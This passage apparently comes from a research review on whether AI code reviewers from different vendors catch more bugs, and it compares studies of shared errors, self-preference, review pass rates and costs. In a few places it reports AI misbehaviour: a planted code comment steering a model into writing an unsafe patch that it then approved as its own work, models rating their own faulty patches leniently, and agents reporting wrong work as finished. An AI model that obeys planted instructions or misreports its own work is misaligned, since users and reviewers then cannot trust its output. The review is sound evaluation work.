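| Proposed cause | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult or ambiguous requirements | More shared failures on edge cases, and the same geometry mistake from several agents | Measured |
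| Same company or same basic design | Matching wrong answers 6.6 and 7.6 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard | Measured, but only as an association |
| Overlapping training data | Bugs in generated code resemble common human bugs | Conjectured |
| Training on other models' output | A model can learn another model's answers this way | Transfer measured, link to vendors' shared errors conjectured |
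| Tuning to common benchmarks | No direct test in these studies | Conjectured |

Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of shared mistakes because vendors all have access to the same public code. The survey of bugs attributes the models' human-like mistakes to this code, which contains many mistakes made by people. To test whether overlapping data causes shared mistakes, someone would have to train similar models on separate collections of code and compare their failures. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT because the vendors don't publish their training data.

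Goel and colleagues tested whether answers pass from one model to another by training stronger "student" models on the answers of weaker ones. On questions that the weaker model had answered correctly but the student got wrong when trained on correct answers instead, students trained on the weaker model's answers were right 42% of the time. Mistakes presumably spread the same way, but the experiment does not show that this is why commercial models share them.

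Vendors that tune their models to the same benchmarks could also leave them with the same weaknesses in areas those benchmarks don't test. The closest evidence comes from Goel and colleagues, who saw a stronger trend towards similar errors in models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the later stages of training play a part, but it doesn't show whether benchmarks are the reason. They also found that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual model design, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

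Sharing a model family does not consistently make models' mistakes more similar. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen small models on questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. When extreme values were kept from dominating, the models' average errors on each question had correlations of about 0.65, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest. Suspected mistakes in the answer key explained little of this correlation, and the paper does not identify its cause. Choosing a model from another vendor therefore may not produce different errors, and a team would do better to test a particular pair of models on its own past bugs.

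### Does a model favour its own work?

The second claim about blind spots has a different history. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models could recognise their own summaries. GPT-4 did so with 73.5% accuracy, according to *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026). Models given extra training in recognising their own text came to prefer it more. Many researchers concluded that a model should not judge its own output.

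However, a model can be right to prefer its own work. If Claude solves eight problems out of ten and a rival solves six, Claude will often choose its own answer even when it judges fairly. Researchers have tried several ways to distinguish a correct preference from a biased one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a model gives its own answer with a trusted reference judgment of that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If it doesn't, the judge may have chosen its own answer because it was unsure about a hard question.

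*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested models on questions with verifiable answers. It found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, and that much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. But models still showed an unjustified preference for their own answers when they had answered badly. Those are the cases that matter in code review, since a reviewer has to catch the writer's failures. Having the judge reason at length before giving its verdict reduced the problem.

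Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, could recognize short Python functions they had written. When shown one function at a time, the models were 49% to 58% accurate, after correcting for some models' tendency to claim any function as their own. Guessing would give 50%. When shown two functions, most models claimed the longer, better-documented one. Claude Haiku identified its own code 84% of the time when the other function was DeepSeek's, which was terser, but only 32% of the time when it was GPT-5's, which it usually claimed as its own.

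Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether models prefer their own code by having two models judge the same pairs of functions without authorship information, and used a third model to identify which judge was the outlier. They found one clear case of self-preference, in Claude Haiku. It disappeared when they removed comments and type annotations and gave the variables neutral names, none of which affects what the code does, so Haiku was apparently responding to style. The functions were short and most of the models were small or fast versions, so the result may not hold for long changes by today's strongest agents. But the study gives little reason to fear that a model will recognise its own code in a fresh session and approve it too easily.

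### What a new session can fix

Models rate their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The model rated its patch in the same reply, in the next turn, or in a new context where the user supplied the patch. The patch was the same each time, so its quality or style could not explain a difference in rating.

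The researchers then checked how well the ratings separated patches that passed the project's tests from those that failed. When the model rated patches in a new context, a randomly chosen passing patch outranked a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. That fell to 92% when the rating came in the turn after the patch and 89% when it came in the same reply. Ratings rose most for faulty patches. In another experiment, a comment planted in the code had led the model to write an unsafe patch. In one setup, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when judging it as its own earlier work.

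Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In the test on unsafe code, average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. The effect came from the conversation, which supports the UT Austin advice to start a new session. Removing the conversation in which Claude wrote a diff is therefore a much more useful precaution than removing Claude's name from it. Unlike with self-preference, more reasoning did not reliably help.

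Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and did not study long sessions, so the size of the effect in ordinary work is uncertain. The 99% figure describes how the model ranked patches on a selected set of issues, not its recall, and a reviewer that ranks patches well may still fail to find the faulty line. A new session doesn't remove every kind of leniency, since Rajasekaran's separate evaluator also approved poor work initially.

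A second vendor's model did not write the patch, so it largely avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but a new session of the model that wrote the patch does too.

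## Does review by another vendor's model improve the final code?

Shared blind spots matter to a developer only if they change the final program. Xiang and colleagues measured this by running hidden tests on each program before and after its review, for every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They used 116 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

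The problems were of medium and hard difficulty and were published after both models' training data ends, so neither model could have memorized the answers. Each model wrote a draft for every problem and then, in a separate call, reviewed its own drafts and the other model's. The reviewer was given the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original draft or a corrected version.

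| Writer | Reviewer | Working programs (of 116) | Pass rate | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
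| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts fixed 26 programs and broke 5. If the review made no real difference, fixes and regressions would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 trials. GPT-5.5's gains from reviewing its own drafts are also unlikely to be due to chance. The harm from GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts is less certain. After Xiang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the probability of a split that uneven occurring by chance was 4.6%, just under the usual 5% threshold.

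### What the second vendor added

GPT-5.5's drafts improved a great deal whether GPT-5.5 or Claude reviewed them. Review by GPT-5.5 increased the number of working programs by 15, and review by Claude increased it by 21, so using another vendor's reviewer added six.

Xiang and colleagues don't report a test of that difference, but their counts imply that the two sets of reviewed programs differ on between 6 and 30 problems. If they differ on 6, all 6 favour Claude, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If they differ on 30, Claude leads 18 to 12, and the probability is about 36%. After the same correction, here for the fifteen possible comparisons among six conditions, even the 6-problem case would narrowly miss the 5% threshold.

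At least one of Claude's fixes changed only the formatting. GPT-5.5 had put a solution between code fences, the markers that set off code in a chat message, and the grading software could not read it. The program passed after Claude removed the markers, which a short script could also do. The paper does not report how many drafts failed for this reason, but the lead is only six problems, so a handful of such cases could matter.

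Claude also solved many more of these problems alone than GPT-5.5 did, 106 against 83. A stronger reviewer from OpenAI might have gained the same six problems or more.

The reverse pairing helps to separate the effect of the reviewer's strength from the effect of changing vendor, because when Claude writes, the reviewer from the other vendor is the weaker model. Across both directions, each model reviews its own drafts once and the other's once, so most of the difference in strength cancels out. The two cross-vendor pairings ended with 200 working programs out of 232, and the two same-model pairings with 204. If changing vendor had a large benefit of its own, the cross-vendor total should be clearly higher. However, the difference in strength cancels only approximately, since Claude had 33 failing drafts to repair when GPT-5.5 wrote them and 10 when it wrote them itself. The totals are also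 close enough that a change in a few programs would reverse their order.

The reviewer affected the result much more than the writer did. Claude's and GPT-5.5's drafts each led to 202 working programs after review, but 210 programs worked when Claude reviewed and only 194 when GPT-5.5 did. This may be because a reviewer that must submit a complete program more or less solves the problem again. Claude did about as well starting from GPT-5.5's drafts (104) as it did starting from scratch (106).

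### Rewriting code that already worked

GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten failing drafts. GPT-5.5 did worse than Claude only because it broke 13 of the working drafts.

Both models broke the other vendor's working code more often than their own. GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Claude's working drafts and 7% of its own, while Claude broke 6% of GPT-5.5's and 3% of its own. Claude's percentages represent only five and three broken drafts, but a model may well be quicker to find fault with a solution it would not have written.

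The instructions probably made this worse. Xiang and colleagues asked the reviewer to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, then produce a final program. The reviewer could return the draft unchanged, but it didn't have to decide first whether the draft needed changes. They suspect that this led GPT-5.5 to rewrite too freely. They suggest asking for that decision separately, but did not test the idea.

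They also suggest that Claude tends to repair a single fault while GPT-5.5 tends to start over. This would explain the regressions, but they did not count the rewrites. Their example of Claude's restraint is a repair to a segment tree, a data structure for answering questions about ranges of values, but their own table lists that repair as GPT-5.5's review of its own draft. Claude also broke a working program in one self-review by changing how it handled optional digits.

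A reviewer that only reports problems, as in most real pipelines, may not improve the code. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer in a separate call commented on LiveCodeBench solutions, and the writing agent then edited them once. The pass rate was 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two, and neither differed from the pass rate without review by more than noise.

Xu and Chen also ran a small pilot in which the reviewer only commented, and they found the reverse. Codex raised an important problem in 6 of 10 answers by Claude, while Claude raised one in 2 of 10 by Codex. Another Claude model judged which problems were important. The answers were analyses of an existing codebase, the tasks differed between the two directions, and Xu and Chen did not measure whether any code improved, so they rightly decline to rank the reviewers. But the pilot is a reason not to generalize from the LiveCodeBench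 result that Claude should review and GPT should write.

### The cost of each extra working program

Xiang and colleagues divide the cost of the reviews by the number of working programs gained, after subtracting regressions. For drafts written by GPT-5.5, review by Claude cost about $1.40 per program gained, and review by GPT-5.5 itself cost about $0.95.

Those averages understate the cost of using a second vendor. A team that already has GPT-5.5 review its own drafts would pay about 13 cents more and wait 45 seconds longer per problem to have Claude review them instead. Over 116 problems, the extra cost is $15.20, or about $2.50 for each of the six extra programs. That is very little to pay to keep a bug from reaching customers, provided the six extra programs reflect a real effect.

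Choosing a better model to write the code was far cheaper than adding a review. Claude's unreviewed drafts cost under 4 cents more per problem than GPT-5.5's, and 23 more of them worked, which is about 18 cents for each additional working program. Claude alone solved two more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at half the cost. None of the reviewed pairings solved more problems than Claude alone, so a team free to choose either model for these problems had no reason to pay for a review.

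A second pass helped GPT-5.5 a lot but didn't help Claude. Claude spent more than twice as long on its drafts, and Xiang and colleagues think it may already have caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading. If so, the value of a review depends partly on how thoroughly the writer has already checked the code. The researchers ran both models at the "high" reasoning setting, though higher settings were available for each by the time they published. GPT-5.5 might have needed the review less if it had spent longer on its first draft.

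### GitHub's test on larger projects

GitHub tested its critic, Rubber Duck, on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real open-source projects. The critic could search the whole project and only gave advice. This setup is closer to how developers use cross-vendor review than a test on contest problems, which fit in one file and come with a precise specification.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code and GPT-5.4 criticized it. Together they closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's more capable model, according to GitHub. This means that

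(Sonnet with critic − Sonnet alone) / (Opus alone − Sonnet alone) = 0.747

The announcement does not give the three success rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If Sonnet solved 40% of the problems and Opus 44%, the critic added 3 percentage points. If Opus instead solved 50%, the critic added about 7.5 points.

Sonnet's score rose by 3.8% on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, and by 4.8% on the hardest problems, which GitHub identified over three trials. GitHub does not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Both gains are modest, even though GitHub expects the feature to help most on these tasks.

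GitHub's result is the best published sign that a critic from another vendor can improve an agent's work on real projects, although GitHub sells the feature. GitHub compared Sonnet with a GPT-5.4 critic only to Sonnet working alone, so the result does not show that the critic had to come from another vendor. A fresh Sonnet session or Opus might have helped as a critic too, but GitHub tested neither. Without the Opus run, it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different from Sonnet or because it was better.

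GitHub also leaves out the cost. A developer with access to Opus could have it write the code instead, and by GitHub's figures, that would have solved more problems than Sonnet did even with the critic.

### A stronger reviewer or a different one?

An older experiment shows that reviewer strength can matter a great deal even when the vendor stays the same. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write a program and then tested it. If the program failed, a model explained why, and the model that wrote it used the explanation to try to fix it.

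When the same model wrote the explanation, the benefit was small. Each repair uses extra model calls, so Olausson and colleagues compared repairing programs with using those calls to write more programs from scratch. On the APPS programming challenges, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten first attempts and one repair of each than with the same total number of fresh attempts. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse.

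The results improved when a stronger model wrote the explanations. GPT-3.5 repaired its programs more successfully with explanations from GPT-4, also an OpenAI model, than with its own. Meta's Code Llama improved with explanations from GPT-3.5 and improved further with GPT-4's. Both reviewers were OpenAI models, so the further improvement must be due to something other than the change of vendor, most likely GPT-4's greater strength.

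Human programmers gave even better explanations than GPT-4. When GPT-4 made the repairs, 33% succeeded with its own explanations and 53% with the programmers' explanations. GPT-4's explanations were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers.

These models are now very old, and the task was easier than code review in that a failed test had already shown that the program was wrong. The reviewer only had to explain the fault and could not raise a false alarm about working code. Still, the result fits the one on LiveCodeBench, where the stronger model was the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's drafts.

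The best evidence that difference matters comes from outside programming. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 openly available models solve and check problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The checker marked each answer correct or incorrect. In the arrangement that Lu and colleagues had in mind, the first model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. They measured the benefit as

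verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are correct, a gain of 22 points. A checker that shares more of the model's misconceptions might accept the same 54 correct answers but 24 wrong ones, which would lower the share of correct answers to 69% and the gain to 9 points.

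Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when their own solutions resembled the other model's, and the gain fell as the resemblance increased. Stronger models were better at checking other families' answers but no better at checking their own. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the newer models already checked themselves while solving, an explanation much like the one proposed for Claude's self-review. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 73% to 96% of the newer models' answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the older models'.

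This supports the developers' assumption, but model strength may explain part of the result. Many of the answers a strong model checks from other families come from weaker models and contain plenty of mistakes to filter out, while its own answers contain fewer mistakes, which tend to be on harder questions. Lu and colleagues also don't define families by vendor. They count Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and do the same for the versions of one model before and after its later training. The finding therefore supports choosing a checker that solves problems differently, which need not come from another company.

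A weaker reviewer from another vendor is useful only if it catches faults that the stronger writer misses. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, all solve the same 285 and all fail the same 51. Almost all the problems that a lower-ranked agent solves are also solved by a higher-ranked one. The overlap score is 0.935, where 1 would mean complete containment, compared with 0.774 expected from the agents' scores alone. Some entries may run the same model in different harnesses, which would increase the overlap, and a reviewer can notice a fault in a program that it could not have written. Even so, these figures give little reason to expect a weaker model to have abilities that a stronger one lacks.

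Guo and colleagues, whose work Xu and Chen summarize, found that a model's size alone did not predict how well it reviewed patches, and that independently checked evidence helped the weaker reviewers. A model's programming score is also only a rough guide to how well it reviews. To separate the effect of a reviewer's strength from the effect of using a different vendor, an experiment would have to give the same drafts to two reviewers that find bugs equally well, one from the writer's vendor and one from another. None of these experiments did so. *When Does a Second Model Help?* acknowledges that its design does not separate a reviewer's independence from its capability either.

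### Newer models that can run tests

The reviewers in the LiveCodeBench experiment could read code but not run it, and both models now have successors. OpenAI found that its own reviewer was more accurate when it could run code, so newer models that can run code might do much better.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model worked through series of 20 requests drawn from the history of real Python projects, and hidden tests showed which requests it had reported as finished but got wrong. For the review experiment, the researchers took 109 wrong implementations by each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. In at least 94% of reviews, the reviewer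 wrote its own tests that ran and exercised the code.

| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Correct implementations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 42% |

A useful reviewer accepts a much larger share of correct implementations than of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 did best, with a difference of 15 percentage points between the two shares. GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the wrong implementations, but it rejected almost as large a share of the correct ones, so its verdict was of little use for telling them apart.

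These results look much worse than those on LiveCodeBench, probably because the bugs were harder to find. The writing agents could run the code before submitting it as finished, so the easy mistakes were already gone. GPT-5.5's drafts in the earlier experiment had not been tested this way. Some hidden tests may also check behaviour that the request did not make entirely clear, although three model families audited every request to prevent this. A reviewer that reports specific faults may be more useful than one that only accepts or rejects code.

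The three OpenAI models judged other models' code much more harshly than their own. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Each also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct implementations, compared with 14% to 34% of its own. An OpenAI model reviewing another vendor's code would therefore have stopped more bad code mainly by rejecting more code overall. Drafts on LiveCodeBench showed the same pattern on a small scale, where both reviewers broke more of the other vendor's working programs than of their own. The other models included OpenAI's other two, so the harshness does not seem to depend on a change of vendor.

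The results for Opus 5.5 better support the idea that an outside reviewer helps. It accepted 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. A greater tendency to reject other models' code, whether right or wrong, can't explain the whole gap of about 16 points, because Opus 5.5 rejected only about 8% of correct implementations overall. It was somewhat better at judging other models' code than its own. But it was also the strongest programmer of the ten models, so the others' mistakes may have been easier for it to see. Three of the other models were also from Anthropic, so this is not purely a comparison between vendors.

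Cuadron and Gupta did not have the writers act on these verdicts, so they did not measure how such reviews would change the final code. They did measure how much correct verdicts would help. When the hidden tests had found a failure, they told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one repair. On average, the share of 20-request series that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs also increased the share of series in which a change broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

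They then added false alarms by rejecting some correct work at random. A single false alarm did little harm, since the code still passed after about 98% of the unnecessary repairs. Perhaps because they could test their changes, these agents did much better than GPT-5.5, which broke 12% of Claude's working drafts. Over 20 requests, though, the damage added up. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the score by at most 2 points, but rejecting half erased most of the benefit, and GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct submissions when it was the reviewer.

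A reviewer can help more by showing the writer what fails than by rejecting the code without saying why. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one round of naming the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds of rejection alone. But reviewers can rarely write a test that exposes a bug the writer has missed. Even Opus 5.5's tests failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in only 13% of pairs.

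## Do reviewers from two vendors find more bugs than two runs of one model?

Counting the bugs found, rather than the programs that work afterwards, measures how well reviewers find bugs, separately from whether the bugs get fixed. Two reviews nearly always find more bugs than one, whether or not the models come from the same vendor. A fair test therefore compares adding a second vendor's model with running the first model again at the same cost.

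### 150 planted errors

For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then plant five errors in each of the 30, from factual mistakes to missing features. Song tested ten ways of reviewing the work, running each three times on every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. The reviewers were Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program compared their reports with the list of planted errors and counted the matches.

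In the main comparison, every reviewer started a fresh session and saw only the finished work, not the request that prompted it. The table shows how many planted errors at least one of two reviews matched.

| Two reviews | Errors matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

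The last two rows leave out one piece of work because a GPT-5.4 session failed on it.

A Claude review paired with a GPT-5.4 review matched 21 more errors than two Claude reviews, a gain of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0; p = 0.006 after correction for three comparisons). But a single GPT-5.4 review matched 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer of this material. The mixed pair matched only six more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, a gain of 4.1 points with an interval of −2.1 to 10.3. This result therefore doesn't show that a team already using GPT-5.4 would find more errors by adding Claude than by running GPT-5.4 again.

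The weaker reviewers' results also suggest that strength matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from a different vendor than Claude, but given both the request and the work, it found 20% of the planted errors in an average session, compared with 27% for a fresh Claude session. Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review to the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair raised the total found by only two errors, to 58.0%.

### How independent were the two reviewers?

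Claude's first review matched 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4's matched 64. If their misses had been independent, the two reviews together would have matched about 96 errors (1 − (94/150 × 86/150) = 64.1%). They actually matched 85 and missed 65. The two reviews shared 35 matches, while independence predicts about 24.

The 94 errors that Claude's first review missed give a better idea of what the second vendor contributed. GPT-5.4 found 29 of them, or 31%, compared with 43% of all the errors. The second Claude review found only 8, or 9%, although Claude's other two runs found 25% and 19% of all the errors. GPT-5.4's success rate was therefore about a quarter lower than usual on the missed errors, while Claude's was less than half its usual rate. GPT-5.4's greater strength alone can't explain this difference, which is the best sign in the experiment that the two models miss partly different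 things. However, the difference depends on a handful of errors from one set of runs.

Song also measures overlap by dividing the findings that two sessions share by all the findings that either made. On average, two Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined findings, two GPT-5.4 sessions shared 59%, and a Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session shared 46%. Changing vendor reduced the overlap, but even when both sessions used the same model, only one of them made 48% of the findings for Claude and 41% for GPT-5.4. Running the first model again would have produced much of the variety that developers credit to a second vendor.

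### The result on code

Only ten of the 30 pieces of work were code, and on those Claude had the higher F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reviewer in the example at the start of this reference has a recall of 3/4 and a precision of 3/5, which gives an F1 of 2/3. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a reviewer can't raise it much by reporting everything.

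On code, Claude's F1 was 40.7% in a fresh session where it had only the code. GPT-5.4 scored 29.8% with only the code and 37.2% when it also had the request. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, scoring at least 40.7% to Claude's 24.5%. Song did not test whether any of these differences could be due to chance.

With the request, GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors in code than Claude did, with a recall of 40.0% against 36.7%. Its F1 was lower because its precision was 35.6%, against Claude's 46.9%. The precision measure is harsh because it counts any report that matches no planted error as false, even if the report describes a real fault that Claude made by accident while writing. Someone would have to read the unmatched reports to learn which reviewer was more accurate.

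Some of the false alarms came from the change of model. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms by other vendors' models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because its training data did not cover it. For example, a reviewer might tell the writer to remove a library function that is newer than its training data. A keyword search produced these classifications, and nobody checked them by hand.

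### How far to trust the 14 points

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Song, and has not been peer reviewed. Song is unusually open about its weaknesses, several of which affect the main result.

The Claude reviews are the least reliable part of the evidence. A Claude Code session ran them and copied the findings into files, and no raw output survives. In one run of a different arrangement, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files, so Song excluded that run. The remaining Claude records are unverified. The three fresh-session runs also varied widely, matching 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figure pairs Claude's best run with GPT-5.4. Mixed pairs still did better across all the combinations of runs, matching between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, compared with between 30.0% and 42.7% for Claude pairs. However, these combinations reuse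 the same few runs, so they are not repetitions of the experiment.

The matching program could have favoured either side. It credits any report that names the right line, even if what the report says about that line is wrong, and nobody has audited its decisions. It also looks for shared keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings: 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, while the work and the list of errors were in Korean.

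GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage. It ran in Codex CLI, which can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. Its reports contain no mention of the answer files, which is some evidence that it didn't read them, but not proof.

Another limitation is that Claude planted the errors on instruction, whereas cross-vendor review is supposed to catch mistakes the writer made without noticing. Claude may be better at spotting faults it would only produce on purpose, or it may plant faults that any model can easily see. The experiment compares how well models find errors in Claude's work, but it doesn't quite test whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes unintentionally.

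Song tried to replicate the result on an older public collection of mistakes in GPT-4 and Llama 2 answers. A mixed pair of reviewers found 0.5 points more of the mistakes than two reviews by the model that wrote the answers, with an interval of −1.2 to 2.2. The models and task differed too much from the original study's for this to count as a failed replication, but it doesn't add support either.

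Finally, the comparison matches the number of reviews but not their cost. Song recorded token use only for Gemini, so readers can't tell whether the cost of one GPT-5.4 review would have paid for two more by Claude.

### The same three dollars, spent two ways

GitHub has compared reviewers from two vendors with two runs of one model at equal cost. It used ReviewBench, a test for AI reviewers that Zhou and Carderera de Diego introduced in October (*ReviewBench*, 2026). According to *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (Help Net Security, 2026), every reviewer reads the same 219 pull requests, taken from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages. GitHub left out many of the tiny one-file changes that dominate the site, because review matters more on larger ones.

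To measure recall, GitHub built a list of the faults in those changes. It collected candidates from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models, then merged duplicates and judged each candidate by the same written criteria. The faults come from real projects, which is an advantage over planted ones. But the list can't include a bug that no person, tool or model noticed, so the recall figures are probably too high for every reviewer. They could be especially inflated for models that resemble the ones GitHub used to collect candidates.

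GitHub tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, alone and together. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of the critical bugs and the best mixed setup caught 66.2%. The mixed setup missed about an eighth fewer.

This is better evidence for a second vendor than Song's main result. The 61.3% is the result for the best one-model arrangement using the full $3 budget, so a team that spent it all on runs of the stronger reviewer would still have caught fewer critical bugs than one that mixed models. Unless the gap is due to chance, the benefit of mixing must have come from something besides the strength of the individual models.

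Luck may account for part of the mixture's 4.9-point lead. GitHub points out that its search for the best mixture included the one-model arrangements, according to *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on GitHub's post. The mixture therefore could not score lower, and only the size of the gap is informative. A wider search is also more likely to find an arrangement that happens to suit these 219 changes. If GitHub picked the winners and scored them on the same changes, the true gap is likely to be smaller than 4.9 points. A gap of 4.9 points would be about five bugs in a set with 100 critical bugs.

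The test also doesn't show whether using different vendors made the difference. GitHub combined two models from two companies, but combining two OpenAI models might have gained as much. GitHub also didn't choose the pull requests by which model had written them. The result supports having two vendors' models review the same change, which is slightly different from having one vendor's model review code written by the other's.

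Results for a particular pair of models also go out of date quickly. Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol reached Copilot in mid-November. News coverage of the comparison followed about two weeks later.

### Why repeating one model stops paying

GitHub explains its approach with a calculation, which 송 repeats. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting a particular bug, two independent runs have an 84% chance of catching it and three have a 94% chance. This is correct for a single bug, because each new session has an independent 60% chance of reporting it. But it does not hold for a reviewer that finds 60% of all bugs, because the bugs it misses on the first run tend to be hard for that model, and it is likely to miss them again.

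GitHub found that repeating the same reviewer helped less after the third run, and attributed this to biases each model acquires in training. The cost grows in proportion to the number of runs, but the waiting time grows much less because the reviews run in parallel and the developer waits only for the slowest.

The first few repeat runs can still be good value. In an experiment with an earlier version of Copilot's cheapest review setting, GitHub replaced a single reviewer with several independent runs. Recall rose by 13.6% and the cost per review fell by 8%, according to Help Net Security, so each new run must have been much cheaper than the old review. GitHub estimated recall from how much extra human review the pull requests needed, so the estimate misses any bugs that people also overlooked.

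### One flaw in common out of 121

A comparison by the software security firm Echo, published in November 2026, seems at first to show far greater differences between vendors. Echo had three models search the code of two Java libraries and one JavaScript package for security flaws. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Together they reported 121 distinct potential issues, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

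Each model searched each project only once, so we don't know how much two searches by the same model would have overlapped. Three runs of one model could produce the same counts. If there were 288 potential issues and a model had a one-in-six chance of reporting each of them in any run, we would expect three runs to report 100 issues once, 20 twice and 1.3 three times. Real runs of one model would probably overlap more than this, because some flaws are easier to find than others. But Echo's counts alone are no reason to believe that models from different vendors find different issues, rather than that every search finds a small random part of what is there.

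False reports would also reduce the overlap, since two models are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw. Echo cut the 446 findings from the nine searches to 152. It rated 74 of these as high or critical and put 55 through an automated test that tried to demonstrate the flaw, and 42 passed. Echo never tested the findings with lower ratings, although one of them was a publicly known flaw that Claude had rated as medium.

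The validated findings suggest that the models may really differ in which flaws they find. Claude found 25 of the 42, but GPT-5.6 Sol found six of the seven in one Java library, and GLM-5.3 found six in the other that both other models missed. A model that was just a weaker version of another would rarely lead like this. A second run of each model would have shown whether the leads were stable. Echo calls the exercise a controlled comparison, not a comprehensive benchmark, and the projects' maintainers had not confirmed the flaws.

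Claude's three searches cost $303, GPT-5.6 Sol's three cost $30 and GLM-5.3's three cost $22, on the terms Echo had with each vendor. For the price of the Claude searches, Echo could have run the set of three GPT-5.6 Sol searches ten times. Each validated finding cost about $12 with Claude, under $4 with GPT-5.6 Sol and about $2.40 with GLM-5.3, although some of the 42 findings may be the same flaw found by two models.

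Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, concludes that a defender who relies on one model may never see the flaw that an attacker finds with another. That would be a strong argument for a second vendor if the models' differences persist over repeated runs. If the differences are mostly random, the defender could get much of the same protection by running the first model again.

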